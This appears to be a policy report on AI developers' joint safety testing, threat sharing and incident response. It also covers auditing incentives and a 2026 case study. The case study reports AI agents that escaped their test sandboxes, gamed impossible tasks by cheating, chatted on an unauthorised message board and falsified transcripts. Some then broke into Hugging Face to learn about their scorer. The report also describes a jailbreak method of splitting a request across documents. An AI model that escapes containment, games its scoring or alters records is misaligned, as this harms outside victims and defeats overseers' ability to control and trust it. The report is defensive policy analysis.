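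Permanent access can weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may come to accept the engineers' assumptions, or hope the company will hire them. They could move between developers every year or two, but they would take knowledge of one company's secrets to its competitor. It is safer for trade secrets to rotate evaluators between teams at the same company and have a second, outside group review their conclusions.

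### What the government testers do

CAISI and UK AISI already test several developers' models, so they provide some of the benefits of a common body. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Later that year, the US institute and UK AISI jointly tested new models from both companies. The two institutes could compare results and divide the work by expertise without either developer seeing the other's model.

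Government testers can also find faults that a developer has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found a way to take control of computer systems that ChatGPT Agent could reach, by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is one favourable example from a company describing its own response, but it shows that a government tester can work quickly when it has access and the developer cooperates.

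In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land. On his first day back in office in 2025, he had revoked President Biden's order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order (Fortune, 2026). Later that month the government restricted Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic complained that nobody had set rules for getting a model back into use. Developers would find a review more attractive if they knew in advance what a bad result could lead to and how to appeal.

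Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to bring together governments that want to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Separately, executives from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles hold developers and deployers responsible for foreseeable harms but are not meant to shape future regulation. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, is their best-known supporter in the industry.

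### Industry body, government or competing auditors

Developers could also choose from several government-licensed private auditors. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a version of this in 2023, in which governments would set the goals, license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Auditors would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw a licence from one that missed too much.

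| | Industry body | Government tester | Competing licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak if a few developers pay for it and run it | Strong from developers, weaker from politicians | Weak if developers choose and pay their auditors |
| Expertise | Strong; members can lend staff and computing power | Strong on national security; pay and budgets limit recruitment | Could grow quickly, but specialists are scarce |
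| Speed | Fast once members agree; slow when they disagree | Can be fast for tests; slower to change rules | Fast, with pressure to finish early |
| Power to compel | Only what members accept, unless a law adds more | Considerable if a law provides it; testing is voluntary now | Comes from the licence and the law that requires an audit |

Competition between auditors can lower standards because the developer is the customer. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each auditor has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires five auditors and publishes only the most favourable report has a 67% chance of getting a clean one. It may not think of this as cheating, since it could honestly believe that the auditors who found the fault were wrong.

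The licensing authority can prevent this by assigning the auditor, or by making developers register each audit before it begins and disclose every result. It could also pay auditors from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment on factory pollution. These rules would remove some of the competition but make reporting more honest.

A government tester avoids this conflict of interest but has others. Officials may go easy on a national champion or punish a company that has angered the president. They may also keep a dangerous capability secret because intelligence agencies want to use it. A fixed term for the director and a duty to tell developers about faults would help, but a determined government could evade both.

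An industry body is the easiest of the three to start, because it needs no new law, and it can draw on the engineers who know the models best. However, developers can also leave it more easily than the other two. The strongest arrangement would probably combine all three. The industry would pay for the tests and supply technical help, independent auditors would run them, and a government agency would decide what happens when a model fails. Each group would then find it harder to hide a bad result, though the developer would have to deal with three organisations instead of one.

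### Does a common body protect the largest developers?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts the need for guardrails but questions who gets to write them and whom they protect. David Sacks made a similar complaint about regulatory capture, though his concerned a law.

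Gomez has a commercial interest in weakening larger rivals, but his company's conduct supports his claim that he does not object to safety rules as such. Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other AI companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed.

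A standards body could favour its founders without anyone intending it, because the founders would naturally write tests that work with their own software and describe good safety practice in terms of what they already do. Fixed costs would also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If meeting the standard costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. If large customers come to insist on the body's approval, a company that cannot afford the process will lose sales even though membership is voluntary.

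Hassabis answers part of this objection by exempting all models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. He would also let any organisation qualify by building a good enough model, and give open-source representatives a place on the board. These replies are more convincing for small companies than for a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the full costs just as it first threatens the founders' business.

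A company that runs its model on its own computers can pass a test by adding filters, limiting access or watching for suspicious accounts. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on these measures, because people who download a model can remove most of its safeguards. A fair test of an open-weight model would therefore have to include versions without safeguards, and the model would fail at a lower level of capability than a closed model.

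Whether a stricter result for open-weight models is unfair depends on what the test is for. If it measures the harm people could do with a model after release, the stricter result reflects a real difference in risk. Open-weight developers can reply that their models also let outside researchers find faults and let companies defend themselves without depending on a few suppliers. The testing body should consider those benefits when it decides how to respond to a test result, but should not change the result itself.

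Other critics think a body run by developers would be too weak. Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, as Stan reports. Both kinds of critic could be right, because a body could be lenient towards the companies that fund it and burdensome for everyone else.

The testing body's published figures would help to show whether it was favouring its founders. Warning signs would include longer waits for newcomers than for founders, thresholds that change shortly before a rival's launch, and exceptions that only founders receive. To guard against favouritism, the body could publish its thresholds in advance, explain each decision and let companies appeal to people who do not work for a developer. It could also provide free test software, so that a company approaching the frontier could see how its models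 compare with the thresholds before it has to pay for a full review.

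## Sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities

A test that exposes a weakness in one model helps other developers only if they hear about it. Attackers often try the same jailbreak on several models, so a developer that learns of one from a rival may be able to block it before anyone tries it on the developer's own model.

### Why sharing and reporting need separate channels

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

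The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year, but pilots had reason to fear confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the scheme since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve an accident or a crime. Accidents must still be reported to the authorities separately.

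The Frontier Model Forum wants a similar division for AI. Information sharing would cover near misses, false alarms and early signs of danger, while incident reporting would cover only events that meet a precise legal definition. Incident response, which means containing and repairing the damage, needs its own staff and plans, because receiving a report does not give an authority the means to act on it.

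Suppose an agent tries and fails to leave its test environment. If telling five rivals could start a legal deadline, the developer's lawyers will want to decide whether the event counts as an incident before anyone sends a warning. The rivals may then hear about it weeks later or not at all. The Forum also warns that broad definitions would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the developer already knows the cause.

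With separate channels, a developer could also describe a serious incident as an early warning and tell only its peers. A law can prevent this by basing the duty to report only on what happened. Telling other developers would then neither create the duty nor satisfy it.

### How the 2025 agreement works

The Forum announced its sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work by its members' lawyers and technical experts. All six members signed the agreement, which covers three categories of information.

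| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, acting without human control |

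Members may use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, improving safeguards, finding flaws in their own systems, designing evaluations, training models more safely, preparing for incidents, doing safety research and writing internal safety rules. A member may therefore train its model on examples from a rival's warning to close a safety gap, but not to make the model better at programming. That limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who has learned how a rival's model works will still know it when working on later products.

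The Forum has not published the procedure for sending a warning, so the details of the following example are invented.

On Monday, testers at developer A find that their unreleased model will help with a cyberattack if they spread the request across several harmless-looking documents. The method works in 40 of 50 attempts. By Tuesday night, A has a filter that stops most of these attempts. The developer then writes a report containing the test prompts, the success rate and the design of the filter, but leaves out the model's name and release date. Forum staff check that the report contains no commercial information and send it to named security staff at the other five members.

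On Wednesday, developer B reproduces the attack in 30 of 50 attempts, C in two and D in none. B tries A's filter, but it also blocks many ordinary programming requests, so B spends a week making it more precise. B sends the improved filter back through the Forum, and A adopts it. C adds the prompts to its regular tests. E and F never reply, so A cannot tell whether they have fixed the problem or ignored the warning.

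The speed of the first step matters most. If attackers have a 5% chance each day of discovering the method themselves, they have a 10% chance of finding it during a two-day delay and a 51% chance during a two-week delay.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Like the Forum's later brief, the update gave no figures and no example of a fix.

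Some of the earliest exchanges used material that was already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes preliminary briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's public threat reports. Such briefings can save time by bringing a publication to the right person's attention, but they don't show that rivals were exchanging secrets.

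The best-documented use concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story published by Hindustan Times in April 2026, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models without permission. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the work said uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies shared.

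The exchange has a safety purpose, because copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects revenue. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one person familiar with their findings. Each member therefore has a strong private reason to contribute, and the competitor that loses from the exchange is outside the Forum. This makes the exchange weak evidence that members would share warnings as readily if doing so mainly helped other members.

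The jailbreak that Amazon found in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 fell within the agreement's first category. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on a Thursday night and that at least five other companies also called. The government had imposed export controls by Friday evening. A source at Anthropic said officials had earlier given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without explaining the threat. It is not publicly known whether Amazon also sent a warning through the Forum.

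Anthropic tried the reported tasks on other models and describes the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. Kimi's developer is outside the Forum, so a warning sent only to members would not have reached that company.

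A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was to blame for the shutdown because it had dismissed the finding instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. Anyone who sends a developer a serious warning therefore needs someone else to contact if the developer ignores it, preferably after a fixed response period.

Outside tests measure the agreement's effects only indirectly. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reported that models varied widely in their resistance to known kinds of jailbreak, even among Forum members. Sharing may have helped all the members, but it had not made their models equally resistant.

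### When it pays to read and not contribute

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that can learn from one another's security work. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the incentives. Two developers each want 10 units of protection, and each unit costs $1 million. If one developer shares what it learns, half of its work also protects the other.

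| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10M | $10M |
| Both share | $6.7M | $6.7M |
| Only B shares | $5M | $10M |

When both share, each gets two-thirds of its protection from its own work and a third from the other's. If A stops sharing, B has to do all 10 units itself, and half of that work still reaches A. A saves another $1.7 million by reading B's warnings and sending none. If B also stops, each goes back to spending $10 million.

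In the full model, too, sharing reduces what each firm spends on security. Security can rise or fall, depending on how well one firm's work substitutes for another's. Sharing can leave every firm better off, but Gordon and colleagues conclude that it will break down unless something rewards firms for contributing.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms compete for customers who value security, so better security increases demand. Each firm chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then sets its price. Sharing can harm a firm if the information leaks. Investment and sharing reinforce each other, so when one firm does more, its rival has reason to do more too. The benefits are greatest for large firms and in highly competitive industries, and frontier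 AI fits both descriptions well.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that customers reward security. Customers may instead penalise a developer for blocking jailbreaks. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Customers notice when a request is refused but don't see the attacks that the filter prevents. A developer that acts on a warning can therefore lose business to competitors unless they install the fix too.

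The content of a warning also affects spending. A warning that includes a working filter saves the recipient work, as Gordon and colleagues assume, but every recipient has to investigate a warning about an unfamiliar danger with no known remedy. Lower spending after a sharing agreement could mean that members have stopped duplicating one another's work, or that they are waiting for someone else to investigate.

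### What other industries' sharing centres show

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect reports of cyberattacks from member companies and send out warnings. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and it now has thousands of members worldwide. Health care, energy and car manufacturing also have ISACs, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC.

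FS-ISAC shows that fierce competitors will pay for a shared warning service for decades. Banks have an unusually good reason to, because criminals who rob one bank often try another, and a customer who loses trust in online banking may distrust every bank. But membership figures do not show how many firms contribute.

Automated Indicator Sharing is a free US government service through which organisations exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving its data, but only six were sending any. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators had dropped by 93%. One federal agency caused much of the drop in indicators when it stopped contributing. The service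 gave companies legal protection for sharing, but that alone was evidently not enough to make them contribute.

When AI developers share warnings, the number of contributors matters more than the number of members. Suppose each developer has an independent 20% chance of discovering a particular weakness in a given month. If six developers share what they find, there is a 74% chance that all of them will know about it by the end of the month. If only two of the six contribute, the chance is 36%, the same as in a coalition of two, but four more companies could leak the warning.

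A coalition could show full reports only to members that contribute, but a member with nothing to report might then send trivial findings to keep its access. Withholding a serious warning would also put that member's users at risk. A better rule would count other useful work as a contribution, such as reproducing a rival's finding, improving a filter or confirming that a model is not affected. Members could also state every quarter whether they have found anything covered by the agreement, so that a member that stayed silent would be doing so deliberately.

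### Settling the terms

Anonymous reports protect the sender from embarrassment, but in a group of six companies, members can often guess who sent a report from the behaviour of the model it describes. Anonymity works better in a large group. In a small one, Forum staff could know who sent each report, pass on questions and withhold the sender's name from other members. Staff could then also see which companies contribute.

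Compulsory sharing would address free-riding most directly, though members might respond by searching less thoroughly for flaws or by sharing only the minimum required. A sensible compromise is to require warnings about severe dangers and leave the rest voluntary. Members would then need an agreed way to measure severity, which they lacked when the government and Anthropic disagreed over Fable 5.

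Anthropic later published a draft scale with five levels, from 0 to 4. The Forum has also proposed one. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, the Forum's version gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The first score matters most. A jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new scores zero on it, however easily the jailbreak works. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but ordinary security scanners now detect the flaw. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against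 relying on the scale before then.

Once the scale is ready, members could attach deadlines to it. They might have one day to send a first warning about a critical jailbreak and two weeks for a minor one. They could add the cause later. The sender should not set the rating alone, since a developer has reason to understate flaws in its own model and exaggerate those in a rival's.

A separate deadline should cover publication. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the developer 90 days to produce a fix before it publishes the details. That may be too short when the fix requires retraining a model, but a fixed date stops a developer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

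Security staff need the actual prompts to reproduce an attack and check their fix. A summary does less harm if it leaks, and is usually enough for managers and policy staff. Members can keep the prompts in a restricted store and send the summary more widely, after removing customers' personal data from both.

Governments can often supply information that developers lack, such as secret intelligence about an attacker. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to show them its threat reports before publication. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on other developers' models. Officials would then have evidence of how serious a jailbreak was before deciding how to respond. To keep voluntary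 warnings candid, the staff who receive them should be separate from those who can restrict a model, except in cases of immediate danger.

Companies outside the Forum may soon have more ways to share warnings. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that SAFE would accept confidential accounts of incidents and near misses, and that no single company would control its findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the accounts of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary rarely makes the news.

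A group that large is a poor place to share working jailbreaks. If each of 120 members had the 5% yearly chance of a leak assumed earlier, at least one leak would be almost certain in any given year. SAFE would be better suited to sharing lessons and defensive tools.

### Signs that sharing is failing

An exchange can be failing even when its members send many warnings. Suppose six members send 40 warnings in a quarter, but two of them send 34. Only 15 warnings contain anything new, because the other 25 describe attacks that are already public, and the typical warning arrives 19 days after the threat was discovered. Most of the group also depends on two companies that could lose patience and stop sharing.

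The Forum could publish figures on its warnings without naming members or describing any attack. The most useful would be the number of members that contributed, the share of warnings that were not yet public when shared, the time from discovery to delivery, and the number of warnings that led to a fix. In May 2026 the Forum promised more updates on sharing over the coming months, but its *Publications* page had listed no new report on the subject by 10 September.

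Members can notice other signs sooner than outsiders. Lawyers may replace engineers on the distribution list, or a member may learn from the press about a jailbreak of a rival's model and then discover that the rival had known about it for weeks.

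## Responding to an incident together

Even a good warning system will miss some dangers. When an AI system causes harm outside its developer's control, responders usually detect the problem, contain it, warn those affected, tell other developers and the authorities, investigate, repair the faults and publish the lessons, in that order. Only the developer can switch off the models it runs, but the victims, much of the evidence and some of the faulty software may be at other companies.

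### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

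According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face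 incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of this improved their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI notices at about this time, and also sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | An alarm leads on-call staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's responders |
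| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its cyber tests | OpenAI's security team, and JFrog, which makes the service's software |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
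| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find a match | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic reviews its own tests, finds three incidents and discloses them | Anthropic, then those affected, then the public |
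| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs | The public |

### Detecting and containing

OpenAI's first warning came more than six weeks before the breach, so the main failure was in interpreting the signs. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in escalating early signs contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

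A coalition can tell its members which warning signs to look for. A company that has never seen one agent leave a message for another may think it is merely odd. If three developers have each seen such messages shortly before an escape, they can agree that staff must always report them to the people who can stop a test.

OpenAI now uses software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Developers could test their monitors more fairly on records of one another's incidents, which would not have been used to develop those monitors.

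Containment has to be fast. The agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the alarm is severe and they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false. Hugging Face has improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

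Shutting down a model can take longer than expected because the developer may miss a copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models by 23 July, then found another copy and shut that down on 29 July. A developer needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is running, and a coalition could require one in its minimum standard for containment.

The agents also used accounts and computers belonging to outsiders. They stored stolen credentials in a stranger's account on one service and launched attacks from an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI could not block this access by itself. If hosting companies joined a common response scheme, a developer could send them all one request to freeze the accounts its agents were using. The scheme would need to verify requests carefully, or an attacker could use it to shut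 down a victim's defences.

### Finding the source and warning others

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the agents ran on. The company advised users to replace their access credentials and said it had reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask about its own data.

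OpenAI and Hugging Face already had evidence connecting them when they compared notes on 20 July. Hugging Face said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies had also come across the same outside account, and OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen.

A coalition could have looked for that match on 16 July. Hugging Face would have sent a short list of technical traces to a shared contact point, which would have asked every frontier developer to search its own records. This would have come too late to prevent the breach, but it might have prevented some of what happened next, because agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of them.

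Finding the developer responsible for an incident is one job that a large coalition clearly does better, because the search fails if that developer isn't a member. With a shared contact point, ten developers and 200 online platforms would need 210 emergency contacts, one for each organisation, instead of 2,000, one for each pairing of a developer with a platform.

Victims need a warning that identifies the systems and credentials at risk, while other developers need one that tells them what to search for in their own tests. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public disclosure, so any earlier private warning either did not reach Anthropic or did not lead it to check.

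Hugging Face went to the police when the attacker could still have been a criminal gang or a foreign government. Once OpenAI came forward, a body that understands models, such as CAISI, would have been better able than the police to judge whether other developers' agents could do the same. A coalition can agree in advance which authority its members should call for each kind of incident. SAFA's planned reporting rules might eventually settle this, but a victim outside the coalition would still need an authority to contact.

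### Investigating with help from outsiders

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

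Developers could prevent this problem by vetting incident responders beforehand and giving them access to models with fewer restrictions. If developers shared the vetting, a responder would need to pass only one check. But the scheme might fail during an incident, for instance if the commercial service is down or the victim cannot send its data outside the organisation. SANS, a security training organisation, says, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Responders would be wise to have both vetted access and a fallback model they have already tested.

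The evidence may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers should keep a second record of agents' actions in a place the agents cannot access. When an incident involves two companies, they can also catch such changes by comparing their separate records.

Wijk and Cotra work for the testing organisation METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Because there was so much material, the team relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and described these analysis agents as often unreliable.

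Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop them sooner. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

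Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on developers for their next invitation will always face some of this pressure. A coalition could reduce it by choosing a panel of investigators in advance and requiring its members to admit them after any serious incident.

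METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner. Members could agree to both kinds of investigation, with a first report due after perhaps two weeks.

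American air accident investigations show how rivals can help without controlling the result. The National Transportation Safety Board lets the airline and the aircraft maker supply technical staff, because they know the equipment best, but it writes the conclusions itself. An AI coalition could similarly have engineers from other developers explain unfamiliar systems. Those engineers should see only what they need, because full access would expose a competitor's research.

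### Repairing common faults and publishing the lessons

Some of the faults were previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, which other companies also use. OpenAI, whose agents had exploited these flaws, reported them and helped JFrog check the repairs. In the notes for one update, JFrog credited OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026). Every customer that installed the update benefited.

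The test also needed repair. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. A fault in a shared test suite can push every developer's agents towards the same bad behaviour. Developers that share tests should also share a list of tasks that appear impossible, and should not deduct marks when a model reports that it cannot finish a task.

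Reports on the incident came out at different times for different readers. On 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gave security managers early advice, and hundreds of them reviewed it. Hugging Face released a detailed technical timeline at about the same time. OpenAI's full report took another month. A coalition can get information out faster by first publishing a short joint warning. It can also help decide which details to remove because they would help attackers, so that the company at fault doesn't make that decision alone.

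Early accounts of an incident will contain mistakes. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that both companies revised theirs, and defends such changes as long as the companies date and explain them. That seems right, because a company that expects criticism for every correction will publish later or say less.

### Did Anthropic's incidents have the same cause?

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved. That is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

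| | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | OpenAI | An outside company |
| Safeguards during the tests | No filters against dangerous cyber activity; other safeguards reduced | No filters or monitoring against misuse; normal safety training kept |
| How models reached the internet | By exploiting unknown flaws | Through wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency |
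| How the developer found out | An alarm, then a comparison with Hugging Face's evidence | A review of old transcripts |
| From first finding to telling victims | About a day | Four days |

The incidents had different technical causes but some conditions in common. Both developers gave hacking tasks to capable models that had fewer safeguards than the models customers use, and both relied on the test environment to contain the models. Neither noticed in time that the environment had failed. Another developer could therefore have learned from either case, even if it did not use JFrog's software or Anthropic's contractor.

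Anthropic named its evaluation partner as Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. The Hugging Face breach took place in OpenAI's own environment, so the two cases did not share that contractor. But Dubach reports that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Irregular and UK AISI, as separate from that breach. Problems at one contractor may therefore have affected both developers, but this does not establish that the problems had the same cause.

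Few contractors can test the most advanced models, so developers often have to hire the same ones. Confidentiality terms may prevent a contractor from telling one client about a fault it found while working for another. A coalition could remove that obstacle with a standard contract clause that lets contractors warn all their clients about a fault without naming the client where they found it.

Anthropic's case also shows how late victims can learn of an incident. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April, so at least one organisation may have waited about three months to hear. Anthropic found all three incidents on Friday 24 July and sent its notices the following Monday. It could reach only two of the three organisations, which is another reason to keep a shared list of emergency contacts.

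### Could an early warning have prevented later cases?

Anthropic's quick review is the best evidence that an earlier warning would have helped, though any conclusion about this is an inference. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It already had the evidence in its records but had lacked a reason to search them.

If OpenAI had warned other developers on 26 May that its agents were getting online without permission, Anthropic could have started its review eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late to prevent an incident in April, but it might have prevented any in June or July, and the victims would have found out sooner. If Anthropic had instead noticed and reported the April incident at once, the OpenAI team that saw strange behaviour in May might have taken that behaviour more seriously.

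A warning would probably have done less to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because knowing about a danger does not help much unless someone has the authority and the will to stop work. By 6 July OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over the package service, and they would have learned less from a rival's general warning than from their own records. Yet the company restarted its cyber tests the next day. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission, although by then the company knew more about such escapes than anyone.

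### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. The policies set out when a company must strengthen its safeguards or withhold a model, but they do not tell other developers, cloud companies or governments how that company would act in a crisis or what it would need from them.

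According to Mengesha, this gap exists because the company that slows its work or keeps a response team on standby bears the cost, while many others share the benefit. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If they set off too many false alarms, they will come under pressure to relax their rules.

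In a made-up example, an alarm sounds during a test, and there is a 5% chance that agents have escaped. Pausing to check would cost the developer $2 million. An escape would do $100 million of damage, of which the developer would bear $30 million. On average, pausing saves the developer $1.5 million, which is less than the pause costs, so it carries on. But pausing saves everyone together $5 million, so the group would be better off if the developer had already promised to pause.

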